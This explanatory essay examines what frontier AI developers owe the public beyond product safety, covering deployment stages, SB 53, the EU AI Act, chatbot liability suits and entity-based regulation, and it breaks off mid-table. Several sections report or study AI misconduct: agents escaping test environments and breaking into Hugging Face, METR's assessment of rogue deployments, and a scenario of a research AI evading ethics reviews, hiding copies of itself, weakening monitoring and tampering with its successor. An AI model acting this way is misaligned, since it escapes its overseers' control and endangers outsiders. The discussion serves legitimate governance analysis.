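# What AI developers owe the public beyond the safety of their products

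## Products, models and developers, and what it means to owe a duty

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called developers, or AI labs. They sell access to their models, and hardly anyone disputes that these products should be reasonably safe. People disagree about whether developers also owe the public anything in the rest of their work. That work includes training models, testing them, guarding them against theft, using them internally and planning stronger ones, often months before a customer sees any result. The question was fairly theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, during what Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described as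 safety testing.

### The product, the model and the company

Most people use a model through a product, such as a chat window or a coding tool. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The product is the model plus everything the developer adds to it, such as an interface, safeguards and terms of use. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction in Recital 97, under which a model becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

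A product can differ greatly from the model it runs on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that run on the same weights. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release with automatic filters for topics such as hacking and biology; when a filter triggers in the company's app, an older model answers instead. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The question "is it safe?" may therefore have different answers for Fable 5, for Mythos 5, and for the file of weights itself, which a thief could run without filters.

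Another category is the company's conduct, some of which has little to do with the properties of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give several examples. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages a safety-critical system, or quietly abolish an internal body that existed to prevent such things. Testing every model on the company's servers would reveal none of this. Their other examples concern how the company combines models. For instance, a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology may share a network with a weak model that has such knowledge. The company's conduct also includes planning, such as deciding how powerful the next model should be, how soon to train it, and how much of the research to hand over to AI.

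### One model in four stages

Suppose a developer called Halden trains a model called Larch. Both names are fictional, and so are the dates.

Training begins on 11 January 2027. Larch has no users or customers to harm yet, but it could still endanger outsiders. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, describes two ways this could happen. Someone could steal the weights and misuse them, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training. METR adds that training is harder to undo than the later stages. Halden can withdraw a product or stop using a model, but if it halts the training run in April, the weights file will still exist and could be stolen.

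Internal deployment starts on 10 May. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes an internally deployed tool, which is already doing work, from one still in development, which is not operational. Larch now writes Halden's code, runs experiments and helps to design its own successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use highly capable models in this way, with limited outside oversight.

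The version of Larch that Halden's engineers use may also differ from anything the company would sell. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request, and permissions that no outside customer would get, such as changing the company's code or launching training runs. Larch has no customers yet, and only employees use it. Third parties could be harmed if an employee misuses it, or if it takes harmful actions that no employee asked for. Customers of Halden's older models could also be harmed if the company uses Larch on their personal data. In the worst cases that Stix and colleagues consider, where a company loses control of a model or gains great power undetected, everyone would be harmed.

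On 1 July Halden makes a limited release of Larch to its first customers, twenty vetted hospitals and security firms. The people at risk now include these customers, their patients and clients, and anyone a customer's careless or malicious employee could injure. Real models have been at this stage and the previous one at the same time. Anthropic, for example, described its Claude Mythos Preview as heavily used inside the company and open to certain customers, but not generally available.

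Larch's general release follows on 20 September, when anyone can sign up. Users may act on bad medical advice, and third parties may lose money to a fraudster who uses it to write emails. If enough businesses and agencies come to depend on Larch, a fault could spread as the failure of a large bank does, a comparison that Ball and Ramakrishnan draw. General release also brings scrutiny, as users complain, researchers and competitors examine the product, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals.

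The stages overlap. In late September, Halden's engineers are still using the helpful-only Larch, now to prepare the training of its successor. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of what the public eventually gets because of this kind of use. A model may also stay at the second stage permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If Halden did that with Larch, a duty that begins with the first customer would never apply.

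### Kinds of duty, and what to ask of each

People who say that a developer "owes" the public something may mean a legal duty, a moral duty or a duty that the developer has voluntarily taken on.

A legal duty comes from a statute or court decisions, and breaking it can lead to a penalty or an order to pay damages. The most general is the duty of care, which is to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others.

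A moral duty applies whether or not a law or promise also requires it. METR makes a moral claim when it argues that the public "deserves to know" how a lab is reducing the risks it imposes. Halden could not rebut that claim by showing that no statute requires disclosure.

Self-imposed duties come from a company's own commitments, most often a safety framework, which is a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of a dozen companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and finds that they commonly include capability thresholds, security for model weights, limits on how people can use a deployed model, and conditions under which the company would halt its deployment plans. A company can also commit itself through its charter. A public benefit corporation, for example, is a for-profit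 company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Looser statements are harder to classify. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's "responsibility starts in training", which sounds like an acceptance of duty, but it is not obvious what anyone could hold the company to because of it.

One kind of duty can become another. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a statute on frontier models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Once Halden publishes a precaution in that framework, it has a legal duty to take that precaution.

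Whatever its kind, a duty stays vague until someone answers four questions about it:

1. To whom does the developer owe it?
2. About which systems?
3. From what moment?
4. Who enforces it?

SB 53 is a good example because it is precise about whom its duties protect, which models and developers it covers, and who enforces it. Its central duties protect people who might be harmed in a catastrophe. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed types. These duties don't help a Larch user who gets bad tax advice. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.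 The Attorney General enforces the act through civil penalties.

Assuming that Larch and Halden are both above the thresholds, Halden's duties begin at different times. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has "initiated the training" of such a model, so Halden qualifies on 11 January. During internal deployment, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of Larch, by default every three months. It must also publish a report on Larch by the day it deploys the model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the deadline is 1 July, when the hospitals and security firms get access. Lending Larch to outside testers in June would not have counted, because the definition excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The thresholds may also change. According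 to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, duties concerning general-purpose models begin at a different moment, when the developer places the model on the market. They do not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with "systemic risk", the act's term for dangers on the scale of a whole market or society, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Kwon and Casper also read the act's provisions on putting a system into service for "own use" as a sign that the act covers some internal deployment. Lawyers could reasonably disagree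 about whether the act covers Larch in May.

Other industries also differ in when safety checks happen. Car makers run crash tests and toy makers check for choking hazards before sale because, according to METR, the main risk is to the consumer. Nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must show the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before they test on people, as Kwon and Casper note. Stix and colleagues look to the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides for lessons about AI that stays inside a company.

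The answers are usually weaker for a promise. If Halden's framework says that the company will halt a release when Larch passes some threshold, it may be clear which systems the promise covers and when it applies, but the framework may not name anyone to whom Halden owes this. Unless a law such as SB 53 makes the promise legally binding, Halden is its own enforcer. A moral duty has only informal enforcers, such as critics, employees who resign and customers who leave.

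### Rules for uses, for models and for companies

Lawmakers who want to turn any of this into regulation must choose what triggers the rules. Use-based regulation applies when someone puts a system to a particular use. Speed limits, for example, bind whoever is driving, in any make of car. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have taken this approach to AI by requiring risk plans from businesses that used it in decisions about matters such as jobs, insurance and health care.

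Model-based regulation applies when a model has certain properties, such as a given amount of training compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took this form. The nearest equivalent outside AI is the regulation of medicines, where each drug has to satisfy the rules separately.

Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of what kind of company it is, and covers its conduct as a whole. Banks and insurers operate under such rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach for frontier AI, give the example of a trigger of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They also note that a law can mix types of regulation, using a model's properties as the trigger but regulating the company's wider conduct. SB 53, for example, applies to developers based on compute and revenue, and its duties extend to internal governance and the security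 of unreleased weights.

The choice changes when the rules first matter for Larch. Under an entity-based law, Halden would have had duties before 11 January because its budget already exceeded the law's threshold. A compute threshold would take effect at some point during the training run, or at its start if the law also counts intended compute. A use-based rule would take effect at the first regulated use. That might be a customer's use in July, or Halden's own in May if the company used Larch to trade on the financial markets.

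There are four positions in the debate over what Halden owes. The first is that Halden should answer for the products it sells and for harmful uses of them, but that training a model does not in itself create special duties. The second is that its duties begin before release, as soon as training Larch or using it inside the company could endanger people outside. A third, more demanding position is that Halden also has duties to the public concerning models it has not yet built, including how fast it moves towards them and whether it should build them at all. The fourth is that governments, not Halden, should decide what the company owes, however far those duties extend.

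## The view that duties should follow products and uses

According to the first position, a customer who uses Larch to commit fraud is responsible for the fraud, and Halden is responsible for defects in what it sells. Until Halden sells something, it has only the duties that every other company has.

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, states this view most directly. Lawmakers punish people who attack others with hammers, but they do not write rules for making hammers. They also left the internet's basic protocols alone and held websites and their users to ordinary law. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has a financial interest in light rules for new developers.

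The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they think regulators are right to concentrate on use rather than development. Their position is milder than Perault's because they make an exception for transparency rules and support accident reporting and whistleblower protections. Frazier (2026), who teaches law, takes a free-market position in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, proposing to leave most AI to "permissionless innovation" and have regulators intervene only against proven risks at the frontier.

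Between them, these writers offer four arguments.

### Harm arises in use

1. Whether an AI capability does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what other tools.
2. The developer usually does not know these things.
3. The law should place duties on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

Therefore, duties should attach to uses of AI and not to its development.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing. An attacker collects personal details from social media, picks out employees of a large company, sends them persuasive emails and then uses the passwords they give away. The model that writes the emails has no information about whether they are for a scam or a marketing campaign. If the developer trained it to refuse, honest marketers would lose a useful tool. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop phishing without taking that tool away, and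 they also work against emails written by people. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly put the main checks where people order the materials.

This is a good argument for having defences outside the model, but a weaker one for leaving the developer out. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that enforcing existing law against wrongdoers should remain the main way to police misuse, but imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each case, while the developer might face no consequences. Ball calls it "fundamentally unjust" to leave the whole burden to government, and therefore to taxpayers. Kapoor and Narayanan see the same distribution of costs as an advantage. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*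 (2026), they recommend that society invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, partly because this "does not impose costs on AI companies". The two sides therefore disagree about who should pay as well as about what works.

A developer may also know more than the phishing example suggests. One request for an email reveals little, but thousands of similar requests from one account form a pattern that the developer can look for. Michigan Public (2026) reported on lawsuits against OpenAI by families of people injured or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that the shooter's account had already triggered a flag for "gun violence activity and planning", and that OpenAI did not tell the authorities. If so, the company had context that the school lacked, and Premise 3 would support a duty on the developer.

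### Nobody can write sound standards for systems that do not exist

1. A sound safety standard has to identify a hazard and a reliable way to control it.
2. Nobody can do either with confidence before people have built a system and started to use it.

Therefore, lawmakers should regulate known harms as they appear, and should not try to anticipate them.

There is some evidence for premise 2. Ball notes that lawmakers wrote several thresholds before "reasoning" models appeared. These models get much of their ability from extra training after the main run, so the thresholds would have missed them although they were plainly at the frontier. Premature rules can also do damage. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government feared encryption software would help criminals, so it restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most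 of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The argument is strongest against detailed technical rules, such as a compute limit or a compulsory test. It is much weaker against duties that don't depend on how the technology develops, such as keeping model weights secure, publishing test results or reporting accidents. Lawmakers could require Halden to secure the weights of Larch's successor without predicting what that model will look like. Even a16z seems to accept some duties of this kind. Its nine-pillar plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, begins with punishing harmful uses but also includes a national standard for model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber risks.

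Waiting for evidence also lets people get hurt, since much of the evidence consists of injuries. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. They use the example to show how long standards take to develop, but road users bore the risk in the meantime.

### Speculative duties help incumbents and neglect present victims

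1. Complying with rules about hypothetical dangers costs money, whether or not the dangers are real.
2. Large companies can bear this cost more easily than startups.
3. Lawmakers and regulators have limited time, and AI products are already hurting people.

Therefore, duties about speculative dangers tend to entrench the largest developers and divert effort from people who need help now.

Perault argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules but a startup cannot, so consumers have fewer products to choose from. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration is a safety problem. If many applications run on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every application that uses that model, as computer worms exploited flaws in Windows when most machines ran it.

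Narayanan and Kapoor also define a "speculative" risk as one where we do not know whether the true risk is zero, but further research could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, but it was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor count a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as a speculative risk. Bias, job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press, on the other hand, follow from people using AI for their own interests, and these harms matter far more if AI is a normal technology.

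How much a rule helps incumbents depends on how lawmakers design it. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties. Frazier replies that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. Ball worries that a fixed threshold captures more ordinary models every year and eventually reaches small firms. These are reasons to update thresholds or base them on company size, but they don't show that a company able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would struggle to pay a compliance team.

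The claim about diverted effort is harder to test. The best recent evidence comes from October 2026, when eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and that they concentrate on present harms to children and other users. The suits also complain about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. So in these cases, at least, officials could pursue both kinds of harm at once. That may not be true of a legislature with time for only one AI bill.

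### Existing law already gives injured people a remedy

1. The law already forbids fraud, discrimination, carelessness and the sale of defective products, and makes no exception for AI.
2. People whom AI injures can therefore sue, and governments can prosecute.
3. The prospect of paying damages and penalties makes developers careful.

Therefore, the public does not need special duties on developers.

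Perault concedes that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need to share information better, but neither requires a law about how to build models. The record of self-driving car companies gives some support to premise 3. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four of them and find that the safer companies did better commercially. Waymo was the most cautious and became the leader. Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

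For chatbots, the main test of the argument is product liability, the branch of law that makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. The two relevant kinds of defect are design defects and failures to warn. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product, so every copy has it. California's Supreme Court set out two ways to prove one in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The injured person can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A feasible safer design counts against the maker. A failure to warn means the maker did not adequately tell users about a risk that it knew or could have known about.

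The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, rely on both in their case against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. If true, this is evidence that a safer design was feasible. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads each defect twice, once in strict liability and once in negligence. Both claims require them to show that the product was defective and caused the death, but only the negligence claim requires them to show that OpenAI was careless.

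### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

US courts have traditionally applied strict product liability to products but not to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a guidebook whose readers became critically ill after using it to identify edible mushrooms, because the book's contents, unlike the physical book, were not a product. A chatbot is like a product in that a company designs it once and supplies it to millions of people. It is also like a service or a book because it provides words, which it composes for each user. If courts classify it as a service, injured people can't bring strict liability claims and have to prove carelessness.

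The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. She also sued its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

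The ruling was important but limited. Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow her. The line she drew may also be hard to apply. Age checks are clearly part of the app and a character's opinions are clearly expression, but a model's tendency to agree with a suicidal user could be either. No higher court will decide the point in this case, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

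*Raine* could go further, but it has moved slowly. OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025 by blaming the boy's misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated the case with eleven others in a single proceeding (National Law Review, 2026, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number could reach 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected that the litigation might last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

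Some of the people suing never used the product. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, claims that ChatGPT is a defective product and that it encouraged his delusions about her before the killing (Fortune, 2025). If the courts accept such claims, a duty about products can also protect people who never used the product. OpenAI contests these claims. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

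### What product duties achieve

Companies have changed their products since the lawsuits began. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters that November. Legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. Still, the changes were to specific features that plaintiffs had complained about, and asking for them didn't require predictions about the future of AI.

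The threat of damages may not work as well for chatbots as it did for self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that a crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty vehicle, whereas researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes. Suicide usually has several causes, so suits like *Raine* may be closer to the social media cases. Narayanan and Kapoor list uncertainty about causation among the weaknesses of liability, along with the risk that liability discourages useful technology.

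A company may also be unable to pay. If it goes bankrupt, people with unpaid injury claims generally have to share whatever is left with the other creditors. Many startups could go bankrupt after a single accident that caused more than $1 billion in property damage, which SB 53 counts as catastrophic. Liability therefore protects people less as the harm grows, unless the developer is very rich or has insurance.

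### If an unreleased model injures a stranger

Suppose that on 20 May 2027, six weeks before its first release, Larch breaks into a hospital's network and disables the patient records while running experiments for Halden's engineers. The hospital has no dealings with Halden. This is plausible, because OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed in November, alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from their test environments in that incident and that OpenAI took days to notice.

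Here the argument from context no longer supports limiting Halden's duties to its products. Halden itself uses Larch, and it knows the task, the permissions and the safeguards better than anyone else. If duties follow uses, Halden has a duty to the hospital in May. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions on companies that build tools that others misuse, because those companies are not directly responsible for the harm, but Halden can't say that about its own agent. The argument from context still limits what Halden owes if someone steals the weights, since the thief is then the user.

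Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to catch dangerous systems early, because a system has to perform well in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions. This is reassuring only if the early trials don't harm outsiders. At Hugging Face the damage happened during a trial, so developers have at least a duty to contain their tests, and that duty begins before release.

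The argument about standards still applies to Larch's successor, which Halden hasn't built. It does not excuse Halden from taking precautions with Larch, because its engineers can already test that model. The point about incumbents is still a reason to keep the cost of any new duty low and to exempt small companies. But protecting the hospital does not divert effort from present victims, because the hospital is one of them.

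The argument from existing law depends on how the courts rule. Product liability offers the hospital little, because Halden has not yet supplied Larch to anyone. The hospital could sue for negligence, although how far that duty extends to strangers is a separate question. Iowa's count about agent testing and the advocacy groups' suit under California's general law against unfair business practices both use existing law to challenge conduct that involves no sale. If they succeed, Perault will be right that the public can manage without a new statute, but the reason will be that developers already have duties beyond their products. If they and any negligence claims fail, people in the hospital's position will have no remedy, and premise 2 will be false for them.

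## The view that duties begin before release

Supporters of the second position would say that Halden owed the hospital a duty of care in May, whether or not Larch was on sale. In their view, release is one of several risky steps, and a developer should meet a standard of care in everything it does that could seriously harm outsiders, including how it trains models, how it stores the weights and what it allows its own agents to do.

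At least one developer, Anthropic, says something similar. In November 2026 the spokesperson who spoke of a responsibility that "starts in training" also told Mills that it "covers how we use models ourselves". The spokesperson added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay is better evidence than the statement, because Anthropic gave up time when it had no product to protect. But Anthropic apparently decided for itself whether to wait and for how long, and supporters of the second position want outsiders to be able to insist on this kind of care.

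If duties began only at release, they might also never apply to some models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was heavily using one model for coding, agentic work and generating data in August 2026, and had no plans to release it.

### Why testing at release comes too late

METR set out the basic argument in January 2025. Most safety frameworks at the time, and much of METR's own earlier work, focused on testing a model shortly before its public release. That timing makes sense if the danger comes from customers, but METR described three dangers with other sources.

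The first is theft. Cancelling Larch's release after a bad test result would not prevent it, because the weights would still be on Halden's servers.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, qualify this point. They think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. But a thief gains more from an internal model. As AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) explains, a country that wants to be at the frontier rather than months behind it has to steal models before their release.

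The second danger is that people inside the company misuse the model. A rogue employee could do this, but METR also worries that a few individuals could secretly decide how to use a very powerful system. Testing the model after the misuse is too late to prevent it.

The third is a model that pursues unintended goals, perhaps before its training is finished. If it had access to company systems, it might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it.

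METR still considers testing before release necessary, but it wants developers to do more and start sooner, by forecasting what a model will be able to do before they train it, securing the weights they already have before they build anything stronger, and testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also argues that secrecy is harmful in itself. If people don't know that a company can generate perfectly realistic photographs, they won't know to be suspicious of photographs, and anyone with access to the model can fool them.

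The point about timing is hard to dispute, since no safeguard can prevent a harm that has already happened. But in 2025 METR mostly described how harm could occur before release, which left open whether the dangers were large enough to justify new duties. It has since collected some evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR examined whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust against security measures, and it expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

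### Two ways an internal model could endanger everyone

Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describe two scenarios in more detail. In the first, a company uses its models to automate AI research and loses control of them as a result.

Part of the problem is speed. Stix and colleagues assume that training methods currently become three times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance. They suppose that AI systems working as researchers raise this yearly factor from three to nine. Efficiency would then triple every six months (9^(1/2) = 3), so the company would make a year's progress in half the time. Each new model would replace the last one as researcher, leaving people less time to check it. The calculation shows how gains compound, but the predicted speedup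 depends on AI systems being able to deliver such gains and keep doing so.

The other part is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the company gives it harder problems and more permissions. Ethics reviews and human objections slow it down, and it gets better results when it quietly works around them. Training that rewards those results also rewards the evasion. Eventually the system hides copies of itself, weakens the monitoring or tampers with its successor. This requires the system to acquire unintended goals, conceal them from tests and have enough access to act on them. Nobody yet knows how to rule out the first two, but the company decides how much access the system gets.

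In the second scenario, the models follow instructions and the company gains power without outsiders noticing. If most of the progress comes from better software, the company doesn't need to build new data centres that would reveal it. An executive and a few trusted researchers could use the model for persuasion, hacking and planning, and in the worst case to attempt a coup. They would need few human accomplices, so there would be fewer people who might refuse or talk to the press.

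This scenario is more speculative, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet developed tests of whether a model would assist a coup. The scenario also poses a problem for their proposals, which they address to companies, because rules enforced by a company's leaders offer little protection if those leaders are the threat. Stix and colleagues partly deal with this by suggesting that the board overseeing internal use should consist of outside experts or, for the most capable systems, government officials.

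### A chemical plant and its neighbours

Chemical law already separates duties about products from duties about how they are made. A factory may use chlorine gas to make household bleach. Product safety rules apply to the bleach it sells, for example by requiring a warning label on the bottle. These rules protect buyers and their families, but not the people who live near the factory's chlorine tank.

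In the United States, other rules cover the tank, whether or not the factory has sold any bleach. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Process Safety Management standard protects workers and applies to a process with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine. The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program protects people nearby and applies above 2,500 pounds. The operator has to study what could go wrong, maintain the equipment, review changes before making them and investigate accidents. It must also estimate how far a worst-case release would spread.

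Congress required both sets of rules in 1990, six years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant used the gas, methyl isocyanate, to make the pesticide. Most of the victims lived nearby, and a safer pesticide would not have saved them if the plant had made it with the same gas.

In this comparison, the chatbot that Halden sells is the bleach, and the unfiltered weights are the chlorine. A study of what could go wrong corresponds to testing Larch before Halden's engineers start using it on 10 May. A review of changes would come before Halden lets Larch launch training runs. The worst-case estimate would cover what a thief could do with the weights and what an escaped agent could reach.

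Stix and colleagues find similar duties elsewhere in US law. Anyone who wants to possess certain dangerous pathogens must first register and show that they can keep them secure. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people it will expose. The rules for research on small quantities are lighter and mainly require the company to assess the health risks and warn the people exposed. A similar exemption might suit a university AI lab, but it would not suit Halden because its research is itself large-scale.

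The comparison fails in two ways. Lawmakers can set a threshold in pounds for chlorine because toxicologists know roughly how much kills, but nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. A chlorine cloud also thins out as it spreads, so the factory's neighbours are the people in nearby streets. Halden's "neighbours" could live anywhere, because a thief can copy Larch without limit and an escaped agent may reach any computer on the internet.

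An internal AI system is also harder to inspect than a chemical plant. An inspector can compare a plant's pipes and valves with a drawing. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal AI system may call on other AI systems, edit the code they depend on and start training runs, so it is hard even to say where the system ends. A scheming model might also behave better during an inspection. Regulators therefore could not simply copy the chemical rules, but the reason for those rules, that outsiders bear the risk, also applies to Halden.

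### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI companies rather than individual models, so that lawmakers would not need a threshold for which models are dangerous. They point out that compute thresholds miss some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered. Compute is also difficult to count, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to include a failed training run, or the computing power that another model used to generate training data.

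A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for them, because a company that found nothing would escape the law. The objection is strong because the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers.

Some proponents of this view oppose addressing frontier risks with rules that apply only when a model is put to certain uses, because a tendency to deceive would arise in training and users could neither detect nor fix it. They also think rules about uses burden far more people than rules for developers do. For example, Texas bill HB 1709 defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.

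Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger counts either the previous calendar year's spending or the spending planned for the current one, so it could cover even a new company. Their approach is modeled on banking. They think a frontier model is more like a financial product, which can suddenly become risky if a bank's procedures fail, than like a pill, which usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

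They list possible duties without endorsing any particular set, although they consider some form of transparency justified. A company might have to adopt written procedures for managing risk, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear plants. A company could also report regularly on dangerous capabilities in anything it is "training, storing, or deploying", which would avoid having to decide what counts as a new model.

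Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two difficulties. A developer might split itself into several companies that each spend less than the threshold. They expect this to be easy to spot in such a small industry, and note that courts and regulators already see through similar tricks in banking and bankruptcy. The more serious difficulty is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models made by companies far below the threshold. They admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination, so they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Their approach would therefore protect the public from Halden but not from a small company that reproduces Larch two years later.

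### What the duty would contain

These proposals fit together fairly well. Before training Larch, Halden would secure its existing weights, forecast the new model's abilities and decide whether its precautions were adequate for them. It would then test Larch for dangerous capabilities and scheming before letting its engineers use it.

Stix and colleagues would have an internal team do the testing and a separate board decide whether to allow internal use. If the board approved, it would set out in writing which employees and which other AI systems could use Larch, and for what. Halden might also cap the share of critical code that Larch could write autonomously. It would monitor whether people and models kept to these limits, share its test results with selected officials, and agree an emergency plan with the government in case the other precautions failed. Some of this already happens. According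 to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before using it widely inside the company.

Outsiders also need to know whether a developer is doing these things. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of disclosure about models that a company uses for sensitive internal work, including models it also sells.

| Category | Example of a question for the developer | What the answer would help outsiders judge |
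|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | How far hidden progress has gone |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | How much the company relies on AI to build AI |
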